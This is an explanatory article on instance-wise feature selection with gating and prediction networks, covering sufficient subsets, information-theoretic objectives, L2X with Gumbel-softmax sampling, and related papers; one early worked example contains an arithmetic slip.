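# Instance-wise feature selection with gating networks, and how it differs from global feature selection

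## Background: input features, masks and the two networks

Instance-wise feature selection methods choose, separately for each case, which parts of the input (features) a machine-learning model may use for its prediction. A hospital model might predict one patient's outlook from a blood test and a heart scan, and another's from a blood test and a chest X-ray. Many of these methods use two neural networks in sequence. A gating network receives all the features of a case and outputs a choice of which to use. A prediction network then receives only the chosen features and outputs the prediction. Older methods, such as the Lasso (a form of linear regression that sets many weights to exactly zero), choose one set of features for the whole dataset.

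### Samples, features, labels and training

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* has an example table of weather readings and test scores. Each row is a sample, and one has a temperature of 15, a humidity of 47, a pressure of 998 and a score of 92. Temperature, humidity and pressure are the features, or input variables, and the score is the label, which a model should learn to predict. In other datasets, a feature may be the activity of a gene, the brightness of a pixel or a word in a text.

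The simplest model multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the results and a constant, the bias. With a bias of 7, weights of −2.5, −1.2 and 1.4, and feature values of 4, −10 and 5, the prediction is 7 − 10 + 12 + 7 = 16. A neuron in a neural network computes the same kind of sum and then passes the result through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network stacks neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy network that sorts pictures into dogs, bears and humans. It has three inputs, seven neurons in the middle layer and three outputs, so even this small network has 42 weights and 10 biases to set.

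Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels, often by squaring the difference. Gradient descent does this in small steps. Suppose a model has one weight *w* and predicts *w* × *x*. For a sample with *x* = 2 and a label of 6, a starting weight of 1 gives a prediction of 2 and a squared loss of 16. The slope of the loss at that point is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so the loss falls as *w* grows. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from *w*. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2.6, the prediction becomes 5.2 and the loss drops to 0.64. A real network updates all its weights at once and repeats the update many times, each time on a small random batch of samples.

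### Why use only a few features

Donner and colleagues point out that a training loss of zero is usually a bad sign, because the network then tends to do worse on new data. This is called overfitting, and it gets worse when features outnumber samples.

Suppose a dataset contains ten patients, some sick and some healthy, and 20,000 genes. Each gene is either high or low in each patient with equal probability, regardless of disease. The probability that any one gene matches all ten diagnoses is 1 in 1,024, so about 20 of the 20,000 genes will match by chance. A model that relies on those genes will classify all ten patients correctly but do no better than guessing on new patients.

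Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, give overfitting as their main reason for restricting a network to a few features per patient. A network that uses few features can still overfit, since even one gene can match the outcome by chance. Yang and colleagues warn that a model free to pick a single feature for each sample might memorize the training set through its choices.

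People also want to be able to inspect predictions. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) give the example of genomics, where feature selection helps researchers find the genes that bear on a cancer diagnosis. They argue that experts can check a short list of features against what they already know. For example, a doctor can object if none of the features listed for a lung patient relate to the lungs. The list is only a partial explanation, however, because it shows which values went into the prediction network but not how the network combined them.

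### One set for everyone, or one set per sample

Ellinson and colleagues use a café's profit as an example. On days colder than 20 °C, profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate, and on warmer days it depends on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. A global method has to choose one set of features for all days, so it has to keep all five, the temperature and sales of the four drinks. An instance-wise method can keep three features on a cold day and four on a warm one. Temperature is a switch feature because its value determines which of the other features matter.

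*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar, illustrative example from medicine. For a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, suggests that heart imaging will be most informative about the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. Hospital data could plausibly follow this pattern.

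The gating network uses the same weights for every patient, and only its output varies. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes this as learning a local explainer globally. Because the weights are shared, the network can select features for a patient who was not in the training data. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for survival analysis, also puts a gate on each feature but deliberately makes the gates global, to learn what matters across the population. It stores one adjustable number per feature, which, together with some random noise during training, sets how far the gate opens. The calculation does not use any patient's data, so every patient in a training batch gets the same mask.

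If the same three genes matter in every patient, choosing features per sample has no advantage over choosing them globally, and it requires training a second network. *Instance-wise Feature Selection*, a set of lecture slides from an interpretable machine learning course at LMU Munich, states that per-sample selection performs better than global selection, which is too strong as a general rule.

### One sample through the two networks

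In the café example, a fictional sample for a cold day is (8, 12, 6, 1, 2). The first number is the temperature in °C, and the others are sales of coffee, hot chocolate, iced coffee and iced tea, in tens of cups.

The gating network first computes a score for each feature. Suppose the score for hot chocolate is 0.5 × (20 − temperature), the score for each iced drink is 0.5 × (temperature − 20), and coffee and temperature always score 6. At 8 °C the five scores are 6, 6, 6, −6 and −6. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), maps each score to a value between 0 and 1, which gives 0.998 for the first three and 0.002 for the last two. Rounding these values gives the mask (1, 1, 1, 0, 0).

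The mask then multiplies the sample entry by entry, giving (8, 12, 6, 0, 0), which is all the prediction network receives. Suppose this network is a single neuron with a bias of −20 and weights of 0.5, 2, 3, 3 and 2. Its prediction is −20 + 4 + 24 + 18 = 26. The full sample would have given 33, because the few iced drinks would have added 7.

| Feature | Cold day | Mask | After the mask | Hot day | Mask | After the mask |
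|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 8 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Coffee | 12 | 1 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Hot chocolate | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Iced coffee | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Iced tea | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Predicted profit | | | 26 | | | 47 |

*Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (Peng, Fang and Li, 2023) gives the same three steps in symbols for any pair of networks. The gating network *f* computes scores α = *f*(**x**) from the sample **x**. A sampling step *S* turns the scores into a mask **z** = *S*(α). The prediction network Φ outputs Φ(**x** ⊙ **z**), where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The sampling step makes training difficult because rounding a score to 0 or 1 leaves no slope for gradient descent to follow, and much of the research in the field has gone into ways around this.

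One way is to let the mask take values between 0 and 1. At exactly 20 °C, the café's hot chocolate and iced drinks would all get a gate of 0.5, and the prediction network would receive half of each value. This soft mask hides little, because the network can learn to double the halved values. It counts as selection only if the gates end up near 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues report that most of theirs do.

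A zero in the masked sample is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the café sold no iced tea or that the gate was shut. Chen and colleagues replace removed features with zeros. Jethani and colleagues describe an alternative, a special marker that no real feature value can equal.

The gating network receives all five numbers every day, while the prediction network receives only three of them on the cold day. In the toy version only the temperature moves the gates, but in a real gating network every feature can influence every gate. A rise in iced tea sales, for example, might close the gate for hot chocolate. A feature with a mask of 0 can therefore still change the prediction by changing the mask. This makes leakage possible, where the prediction network can infer the answer from the pattern of kept features itself.

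The gating network takes every feature as input, so gating doesn't reduce the number of features to measure. Even if the network keeps only three of 20,000 genes for a patient, a laboratory must first measure all 20,000. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) addresses the related problem of choosing which features to measure within a budget. Its selector receives only the features acquired so far and a record of which ones they are, then picks the next one to acquire, as a doctor might order one test after another.

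### Explaining a finished model, or building a sparse one

The same two networks can also help explain an existing model. Chen and colleagues start with a trained model that is too complicated to understand, run samples through it and record its output probabilities. The prediction network then learns to reproduce those probabilities from the kept features, and the gating network learns to keep the features that make this possible. The original model never changes. The resulting masks show which features its output depends on.

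Yang and colleagues do not start from an earlier model. They train both networks from scratch on the real labels and use the pair as the final model. They object that explaining a finished model comes too late to reduce its overfitting, which seems right because its weights are already fitted to all the features.

Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, call the two settings "Post-Hoc" and "In-Situ". The difference affects which masks count as correct. If a model detects pneumonia largely from a marker that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner of its images, a good explanation of that model must select the corner. For a sparse predictor trained on real diagnoses, selecting the corner would be a fault, at least if the aim is to learn about lungs. Senetaire and colleagues also consider mixed cases, such as freezing a trained prediction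 network and training only the gating network against the real labels. The masks then explain the combined system rather than how the frozen network makes its predictions.

Yoon, Jordon and Schaar's *INVASE* trains a gating network and a prediction network together with a third, "baseline" network that uses every feature. Papers classify the method differently. Senetaire and colleagues list it as a way of explaining a model, and Yang and colleagues say that it imitates the baseline. Jethani and colleagues instead read the formula as using the baseline only to steady the training, without changing the objective for the other two networks. This reading seems better, since the baseline's term in the formula contains neither the mask nor the prediction network. If so, INVASE is also a sparse predictor when trained on real labels.

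### Early history and the names of the networks

Much of the two-network design already existed in 2016, in work on text. Earlier researchers had asked people to mark the passages that justified a label, and had used these "rationales" as extra training data. Others had built attention models, which give each word a weight but still use every word. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, wanted the network to find the rationales without human markings.

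Lei and colleagues used about 1.5 million beer reviews, in which customers had rated a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste. One network, the generator, assigns each word in a review a probability of being selected. A second, the encoder, predicts the rating from the selected words alone. They trained the two networks jointly to minimize a loss that combines the squared error of the predicted rating, a penalty for each selected word, and a penalty for each break in the selection, so that the selected words form phrases. For a five-star rating of a beer's appearance, a suitable rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

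Lei and colleagues tested the generator on about 1,000 reviews in which each sentence was labelled with the aspect it discussed. When predicting appearance, the best version of the generator selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these were in sentences about appearance. An attention model that selected 13% reached 80.6%, and a linear classifier based on single words and word pairs reached 38.3%. For palate, the generator reached only 80.2%, though this was well above the attention model's 65.3%. The test is lenient because any word in the right sentence counts as a hit, even "the". Lei and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that people can interpret a short selection.

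Two years later, Chen and colleagues extended the idea beyond text, calling it "instancewise feature selection", and used it to explain trained models. Their method, L2X, selects the same number of features for every sample, while INVASE lets the number vary. Senetaire and colleagues later showed that L2X, INVASE, the 2016 rationale method and REAL-X (Jethani and colleagues) fit one statistical framework and differ mainly in how they draw the mask, how they limit its size and what they put in place of the removed features.

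The names never settled. The table gives each group's words for the two networks.

| Source | Gating network | Prediction network |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | generator | encoder |
| Chen and colleagues | explainer | no special name |
| Yoon and colleagues | selector | predictor |
| Jethani and colleagues | selector model | predictor model |
| Yang and colleagues | gating network | prediction network |
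| Senetaire and colleagues | selector | predictor |
| Peng and colleagues | ChoiceNet | PredictNet |
| Ellinson and colleagues | Hide | Seek |

"Gating network" and "prediction network" are the clearest of these names, and "selector" and "predictor" mean the same things. "Encoder" can mislead because elsewhere in machine learning it usually means a network that compresses its input, whereas Lei and colleagues' encoder outputs the rating. Feature selection is called "instance-wise", "local" or "sample-specific" when two samples may get different masks.

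## When a few features are enough for one prediction

Write p(y | x) for the probability of label y given every feature of a sample x, and p(y | x_S) for its probability given only the values of the features in a set S. For each sample, Ellinson and colleagues look for the smallest S that satisfies

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x)

for every label y. A set that satisfies this equation is a sufficient subset. Jethani and colleagues use the same condition and credit it to INVASE. They add that p(y | x) can come from the population behind the data or from a trained model.

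p(y | x_S) is the frequency of each label among everyone in the population who shares the kept values. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain age and troponin level die within a year. If the risk given one such patient's complete record is also 30%, then age and troponin are sufficient for that patient. They are not sufficient for a patient with the same age and troponin level who also has kidney failure, if the complete record puts that patient's risk at 60%.

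### An example with two bits

Let x1 and x2 be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the label be y = x1 · x2, which is 1 only when both flips are 1.

| x1 | x2 | y | p(y = 1) given x1 alone | p(y = 1) given x2 alone | Smallest sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | either bit |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | x1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | x2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | both bits |

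One feature is enough in three of the four equally likely cases, because a single 0 makes the product 0. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.25 features. A global method needs both bits for every sample, because x1 alone does not determine y when x1 is 1.

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, find a similar gain with real data. They study algorithms that choose a few facts about a case to show to a person making a decision. Using survey data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, they let an algorithm show up to ten features of each home. Choosing the features separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same ones every time. They used a statistical model of how people form beliefs in place of human participants, so the result does not show how well real buyers or valuers would do.

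### Reading the values, or the choice as well

In the table, p(y = 1) given x1 = 1 is 1/2 because x2 is still a fair coin. That holds only for a reader who ignores why x1 was shown. If the gating network keeps x1 whenever y is 0 and x2 whenever y is 1, anyone who knows this rule can tell the label from which bit is visible, without looking at its value.

Guo and Spiess call a reader who knows and uses the selection rule "sophisticated", and one who uses only the feature values "naive". If I is the set of visible features and σ is the rule that picks them, the naive reader relies on P(· | X_I) and the sophisticated reader on P(· | X_I, σ(X) = I). The definition of a sufficient subset uses the naive probabilities. A prediction network can still learn the rule during training, which is the leakage problem covered in a later section. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*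 (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) studies explanations with this problem, which predict the label better than the values in them seem to allow.

### Measuring how far a subset falls short

Few subsets satisfy the equation exactly in real data, so training needs a measure of how far a subset is from satisfying it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the true probabilities p with a second set of probabilities q by averaging log(p/q) over the labels, weighting each label by its true probability. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The KL divergence is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise, so a subset is sufficient when the KL divergence between p(y | x) and p(y | x_S) is zero.

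For the sample (1, 1) in the two-bit example, y = 1 is certain given both features. Given x1 alone, the probability of y = 1 is 1/2, and the KL divergence is log(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. With no features, the probability is 1/4, and the KL divergence is 2 bits.

Mutual information is a related quantity that applies to the whole population instead of one sample. Chen and colleagues describe it as how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the two-bit example, y is 1 a quarter of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Seeing x1 determines y half of the time and leaves 0 and 1 equally likely the other half, so 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain on average. The mutual information between x1 and y is therefore 0.31 bits. For both bits together, it is all 0.81 bits.

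### Why cross-entropy is enough

A dataset contains labels, but it doesn't contain p(y | x), so it seems impossible to compute the KL divergence. Ellinson and colleagues set out the algebra that gets around this:

1. For one sample, the KL divergence is the average of log [p(y | x) / p(y | x_S)] over the possible labels.
2. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so this equals the average of log p(y | x) minus the average of log p(y | x_S).
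3. The average of log p(y | x) does not contain S. It has the same value whichever features the gating network keeps.
4. The S that minimizes the KL divergence is therefore the S that minimizes the average of −log p(y | x_S), which is the cross-entropy.

For example, suppose label 1 has a probability of 0.9 given all of a sample's features, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 given three candidate subsets.

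| p(y = 1) given the subset | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The two columns always differ by 0.47, the uncertainty left in the label even with every feature, so they rank the subsets in the same order. A training program can estimate the cross-entropy using only the probability that p(y | x_S) gives to each sample's actual label, and the prediction network estimates p(y | x_S).

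Cross-entropy alone never favors dropping a feature, because the complete sample always reaches the lowest value. Ellinson and colleagues add a sparsity penalty of λ for each feature kept, and in their proofs they assume λ is small enough to keep every important feature. In the two-bit example, when y is 0, the cross-entropy is 0.42 bits without any features, and one well-chosen bit reduces it to zero. If λ is below 0.42, the best choices are those in the first table. If λ is between 0.42 and 1, keeping nothing when y is 0 and both bits when y is 1 gives the lowest penalized loss. Above 1, keeping nothing always gives the lowest loss. The penalized loss therefore agrees with the definition only if λ is low enough, and with real data nobody knows that threshold in advance.

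### Theorem 1 of *Learning to Explain*

Chen and colleagues' method, L2X, looks for the selector that maximizes the mutual information between the label and a given number k of selected features. For each sample x, the best selector picks the subset S of size k that minimizes the expected value of log [1 / p(Y | x_S)], where the label Y follows p(y | x) (Theorem 1 of their paper).

This quantity is the length of a message, because an efficient code uses about log(1/q) bits for a label of probability q, so likely labels get short codewords. For each sample, the best selector picks the features that let someone send the label in the fewest bits on average, using a code based on those features alone.

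The proof starts with the mutual information, which equals the average of log p(y | x_S) plus the label's uncertainty. That uncertainty doesn't depend on the features chosen, so maximizing the mutual information is the same as minimizing the average message length. This average has one term per sample, and the choice of S for one sample doesn't affect the other terms. Picking the best subset for each sample is therefore at least as good as any other rule, including a random one. For the converse, Chen and colleagues suppose that an optimal selector picks a worse subset for some group of samples with non-zero probability. Its average message length would then be longer than the minimum, so it could not be optimal. When several subsets tie, any of them will do.

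The argument assumes the naive reading, in which p(y | x_S) stays the same whatever rule picked S. The converse fails without this assumption. In the two-bit example with k = 1, the rule that keeps x1 when y is 0 and x2 when y is 1 is a counterexample. The display gives a reader who knows this rule all 0.81 bits about the label, the most possible. Yet the rule keeps x1 for the sample (1, 0), where Theorem 1 requires x2.

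A fixed k also conflicts with the goal of finding the smallest sufficient subset. With k = 1, the subset for the sample (1, 1) is missing one necessary feature, and with k = 2, the subset for each of the other three samples includes one unnecessary feature.

### Features that only work together

Suppose y is 1 when exactly one of two fair bits is 1, a rule called XOR. Knowing one bit leaves y at 50–50, the same as knowing neither, but the two bits together determine it. Every sample needs both bits, so per-sample selection has no advantage over global selection here. *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022), a neuroscience paper, describes XOR as a case of purely synergistic information and contrasts it with AND, where a single input carries some information by itself.

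The definition works for XOR because it compares whole subsets. But a procedure that adds one feature at a time and stops when no single feature helps would stop before selecting any.

Under a looser condition, adding a feature can turn a set that is enough for one prediction into one that isn't. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) requires only that the model's prediction stay the same with probability at least δ when the kept values are fixed and the rest are drawn from the data. Take the sample (1, 0) in the two-bit example, with y = 0 and δ = 0.7. The empty set qualifies, because y is 0 in 75% of all cases. Adding x1 = 1 lowers the probability to 50%, so the larger set fails. Adding a feature can't lower the average probability over all samples, which in this example is 62.5% with no features, 75% with x1 and 100% with both.

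This irregularity makes the search hard. Bassan and colleagues report that, even for a decision tree, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset that meets the looser condition for one sample and has no removable features, unless P = NP (meaning that every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve). For the whole population, they prove that one can find a subset by starting with all the features and removing them one at a time. A gating network avoids the search by learning to predict the subset, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest one.

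### Duplicated and correlated features

If we add a third bit, x3, that always equals x1, then either x1 or x3 alone is sufficient for the sample (0, 1, 0), and the definition doesn't favor one over the other. Similarly, two gating networks trained on the same data could select different genes for the same patient and both be right. If a benchmark's answer key lists only x1, selecting x3 will be scored as a mistake.

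In *Instance-wise Feature Grouping*, Masoomi, Wu and colleagues (2020) define two kinds of redundancy. Here I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, and I(A; B | Z) is their mutual information given Z.

- A feature Xj is *representation redundant* with respect to a set Z if I(Xj; X) ≠ 0 and I(Xj; X | Z) = 0, where X stands for all the features together. Once Z is known, Xj adds nothing about the features.
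- It is *relevant redundant* with respect to Z if I(Xj; Y) ≠ 0 and I(Xj; Y | Z) = 0. Once Z is known, Xj adds nothing about the label.

A temperature in Fahrenheit is representation redundant if Z contains the Celsius reading. If gene A causes a disease and usually, but not always, switches on gene B, then B adds no information about the disease once A is known. This is relevant redundancy without representation redundancy, because A does not determine B.

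Masoomi and colleagues informally describe representation redundancy as high dependence, but their formula is stricter. Because Xj is one of the features in X, the second condition holds only if Z completely determines Xj. Their definition of relevant redundancy also misses some obvious duplicates. If y is the XOR of x1 and x2, and x3 copies x1, then x3 alone has no mutual information with y, so it fails the first condition even though it adds nothing to x1 and x2.

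Both definitions also average over the population. In the two-bit example, x2 is not redundant given x1 because it matters half the time, but it adds nothing for any sample with x1 = 0.

Masoomi and colleagues point out that the Lasso tends to keep just one of several redundant features, though a biologist may want to see all of them. Their method sorts each sample's features into groups and selects whole groups, so two interchangeable genes can appear together.

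A prediction can have several smallest sufficient subsets even when no features are redundant. For example, if y is the majority value of five independent bits and a sample has five 1s, any three bits determine y, so there are ten smallest subsets. With 21 bits, all 1s, there are 352,716. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that the number of smallest subsets for a single prediction can grow exponentially with the number of features. They count a subset as sufficient only if the prediction stays the same whatever values the removed features take. Under this definition, they also prove that there is only one irreducible set that is sufficient for all samples at once. In the five-bit example, it contains all five bits.

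That uniqueness depends on considering every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur. In data where x3 always equals x1, a global method also has to choose between {x1, x2} and {x3, x2}.

An irreducible subset, one that stops being sufficient if it loses any feature, need not be the smallest. Suppose y is 1 if x1 is 1 or if both x2 and x3 are 1, and take the sample (1, 1, 1). The smallest sufficient subset is {x1}. A procedure that tries to remove features in order removes x1 first, because x2 and x3 still determine the label, and ends with {x2, x3}.

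### Noisy labels and coincidences

Suppose a clerk records the wrong label for a random 10% of samples in the two-bit example. The probability that y is 1 becomes 0.9 for the sample (1, 1) and 0.1 for the others. The smallest sufficient subsets and their average size of 1.25 stay the same, because the condition compares probabilities, not labels. Predictions will be wrong 10% of the time whether they use a sufficient subset or all the features, so errors alone do not show that a subset is too small.

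Exact equality is a bigger problem when many features each matter slightly. If 50 genes each shift a patient's risk by a fraction of a percent, the exact definition will usually require all 50. The sparsity penalty and the threshold δ both allow a short list that is nearly as good.

Equality can also hold by accident. Suppose 10% of all patients have a heart attack, smoking raises the risk and exercise lowers it. For a smoker who exercises, the two effects may cancel, leaving a risk of exactly 10%. The empty set of features is then sufficient for this patient, even though both habits matter. The strict condition of Bassan, Amir and Katz rules this out, but it tends to produce long lists of features.

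Such accidents do not happen when all samples share one feature set. *MinShap* (2026) proves that, with a loss such as cross-entropy, a global subset predicts as well as all the features exactly when the label is independent of the removed features given the kept ones. The per-sample equation guarantees much less because it only requires the probabilities to match at one point.

### Switch features

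Let s, a and b be independent fair bits, and let y equal a when s is 0 and b when s is 1. For the sample s = 0, a = 1, b = 0, keeping only a makes the probability of y = 1 equal to 3/4, because there is still an even chance that s is 1 and b determines y. Keeping both s and a makes y = 1 certain. The smallest sufficient subset is {s, a}, so the definition counts the switch s as necessary for this sample.

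However, if a and b are both 1, {a, b} is also sufficient, because the switch s makes no difference. Every sample in this example needs exactly two features, while a global method needs all three. When a and b take continuous values, they are almost never equal, so the switch is nearly always necessary. Chen and colleagues likewise count the switch as a true feature of every sample in their test data. Jethani and colleagues show that jointly trained networks can nevertheless leave it out, because the choice to keep a rather than b already reveals the value of s.

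### What a sufficient subset leaves out

Two different rules can have the same sufficient subset for a sample. Suppose one rule is the product rule and the other makes y equal to 1 when two bits are the same. For the sample (1, 1), both rules give y = 1, and the smallest sufficient subset under each contains both bits. But the rules give opposite labels at (0, 0), so the subset alone does not identify the rule. It also does not show whether a feature raised or lowered the probability.

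A sufficient set of features also does not show what would change the prediction. For the sample (0, 0) under the product rule, one bit is enough to explain why y is 0, but flipping that bit leaves y at 0. Both bits must flip to make y 1. Bassan, Amir and Katz treat the features whose change can alter a prediction as a separate kind of explanation, called a contrastive reason.

Finally, the definition is based on association, not causation. Most people with an insulin prescription have diabetes, so the prescription may be nearly sufficient to predict the diagnosis, but it does not cause the disease. *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation* (Panda et al., 2021) proposes a causal version that picks the features with the greatest causal effect on a model's output. If a model relies on the prescription, this method could well select it, because removing it from the input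 would change the output. The selection would correctly describe the model, but it would not show what causes diabetes.

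## Training the gating network with a fixed number of features or a price per feature

Rounding a gate to 0 or 1 makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't train the gating network. If the café's gating network raises the gate for hot chocolate from 0.70 to 0.71, the gate still rounds to 1 and the loss stays the same, so the gradient gives no direction for adjusting the gate.

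Trying every mask would avoid the need for gradients, but a sample with d features has 2^d masks, which is 2,048 for 11 features and about 10^30 for 100, too many to try. Fixing the number of kept features does not help much, since there are about 2.6 × 10^19 ways to pick ten words from a 400-word review.

During training, L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019) both sample the mask from probabilities output by the gating network and minimize the expected loss over the possible masks. This expected loss is differentiable with respect to the probabilities, and the two methods estimate its gradient differently. In L2X the user fixes the number of selected features, k, whereas INVASE adds a penalty λ to the loss for each feature it keeps.

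### L2X's lower bound

L2X looks for the k features with the most mutual information with the label, which by Theorem 1 are the features with the highest average log p(Y | x_S). For a real model, nobody can compute p(Y | x_S). With ten words of a film review, it would mean averaging the model's output over every possible review that has those ten words in those places. Chen and colleagues therefore put an approximation q, computed by the prediction network, in its place:

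1. For a given subset and its values, let Y follow p(· | x_S). The average of log p(Y | x_S) − log q(Y | x_S) is then the KL divergence between p and q.
2. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average of log q(Y | x_S) is at most the average of log p(Y | x_S).
3. Averaging over all samples and adding the label's own uncertainty H(Y) gives I(X_S; Y) ≥ E[log q(Y | x_S)] + H(Y).

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the mutual information and equals it when q matches p. Suppose label 1 has a true probability of 0.7 given the subset and the prediction network outputs 0.6. The average of log₂ p is −0.881 and the average of log₂ q is −0.912, so the bound is 0.031 bits too low.

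H(Y) doesn't depend on either network, so training only has to maximize E[log q(Y | x_S)]. This value rises when the prediction network gets closer to the true distribution of Y given x_S and when the gating network selects better subsets, so one objective can train both. But if the prediction network is weak, the gating network can learn to select the subsets that this particular network predicts best from, rather than the most informative ones.

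In principle, q needs a separate function for each subset of features. Chen and colleagues use a single network for all subsets, since replacing removed features with zeros keeps the number of inputs at d. For text, they replace a removed word's entire vector with zeros.

Like Theorem 1, the derivation assumes the naive reading. But in training, Y comes from the model's output for the whole sample, so a prediction network that learns the selection rule can score higher than the naive mutual information. The score is then no longer a lower bound on that mutual information.

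### The Gumbel-softmax formula

Suppose the gating network wants to pick one of d features, with probabilities p₁ to p_d. For each feature, draw a number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and turn it into Gumbel noise:

Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

The feature with the largest log pᵢ + Gᵢ is feature i with probability exactly pᵢ. All the chance is now in the uᵢ, which do not depend on the network's weights. Picking the largest value still has no slope, so the Gumbel-softmax formula softens it:

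Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

The Cᵢ are positive and add up to 1. The temperature τ sets how close they come to a clean choice. Here is one draw for three features:

| Feature | p | u | G | log p + G | C at τ = 1 | C at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.37 | −0.14 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.19 | −2.49 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

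Feature 2 wins this draw although feature 1 is twice as probable. Over many draws it wins 30% of the time.

The slope of Cᵢ with respect to log pᵢ is Cᵢ(1 − Cᵢ)/τ. At τ = 0.1, which Chen and colleagues used in all their experiments, the slope is 2.5 when C is 0.5 but only about 0.1 for the values in the last column. A low temperature gives mask values near 0 or 1, but slopes that are mostly tiny and sometimes large. Raising the temperature makes the slopes steadier but blurs the mask. At τ = 1, for example, the prediction network would receive 59% of feature 2 and 38% of feature 1.

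To pick k features, L2X repeats the draw k times with fresh noise, which gives k vectors C¹ to Cᵏ. The mask V contains each feature's largest value across these vectors, Vᵢ = maxⱼ Cᵢʲ. If two draws give (0.01, 0.99, 0.00) and (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), the mask is (0.97, 0.99, 0.01). Taking the maximum instead of the sum keeps every gate at 1 or below even if two draws pick the same feature.

One training step of L2X goes as follows:

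1. Take a batch of samples and record the output probabilities that the model being explained gives for each one. The true labels play no part.
2. Run the gating network to get d scores per sample. The scores take the place of the log pᵢ.
3. For each sample, draw k sets of Gumbel noise, compute C¹ to Cᵏ and take the entry-by-entry maximum, V.
4. Multiply the sample by V and pass the result to the prediction network.
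5. Compute the cross-entropy between the recorded probabilities and the prediction network's output.
6. Follow the slope back through V and update the weights of both networks together.

After training, the gating network runs once on each new sample, without noise, and the k features with the highest scores are the explanation.

### L2X's tests on film reviews and digits

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four artificial datasets where they knew which features determined the label. They trained a neural network on each and compared how highly L2X and five other explainers ranked those features. L2X did best on two datasets, including one with a switch feature, and was among the best on the other two. They set k to the number of true features, which a user with real data would not know.

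The larger test used 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, half for training and half for testing. The model to be explained was a small neural network that classified reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. L2X was set to select ten words from each review, and the average review has 231. When Chen and colleagues blanked out all the other words and ran the original model again, its prediction matched the one for the full review in about 91% of cases.

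Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also saw the ten words for 500 of the reviews and judged whether each review was positive or negative. Their averaged answers matched the model's prediction in 84.4% of cases. In an earlier study, people who read whole reviews matched it in 83.3%. The 84.4% excludes reviews that the workers rated neutral because the ten words conveyed no sentiment or mixed sentiment, which probably inflates the figure.

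In a second version, the model read reviews sentence by sentence and L2X picked a single sentence. That sentence alone led to the same prediction as the full review in 84% to 85% of cases, and human readers agreed with the model in 77.4%.

Chen and colleagues trained a network that told handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.7% accuracy. They divided each image into 49 patches of 4 × 4 pixels and had L2X select four, from 211,876 possible sets. The selected patches gave the same classification as the full image for 95.8% of the 1,984 test images.

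These scores show that the selected features are enough to reproduce the model's prediction. They are weaker evidence that the model relied on those features, because the gating network reads the whole review before selecting them. If the network predicts that the model will classify a mixed review as positive, it can select ten positive words, which the model will also classify as positive. Jethani and colleagues' subsequent single-pixel result, covered in a later section, is a concrete example of this problem.

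### Repeated draws and the 2019 correction

L2X's k draws are independent, so two of them can pick the same feature. The mask then keeps fewer than k. Xie and Ermon (2019), in *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, point to this defect and replace the k separate draws with a single one. They add Gumbel noise to the scores once and take the k largest totals. This is the same as drawing k features one after another without putting any back. For the three features above and k = 2, the probabilities differ a great deal:

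| Features kept | L2X's independent draws | Xie and Ermon's single draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 36% | 71% |
| 1 and 3 | 12% | 22% |
| 2 and 3 | 6% | 8% |
| only one feature | 46% | 0% |

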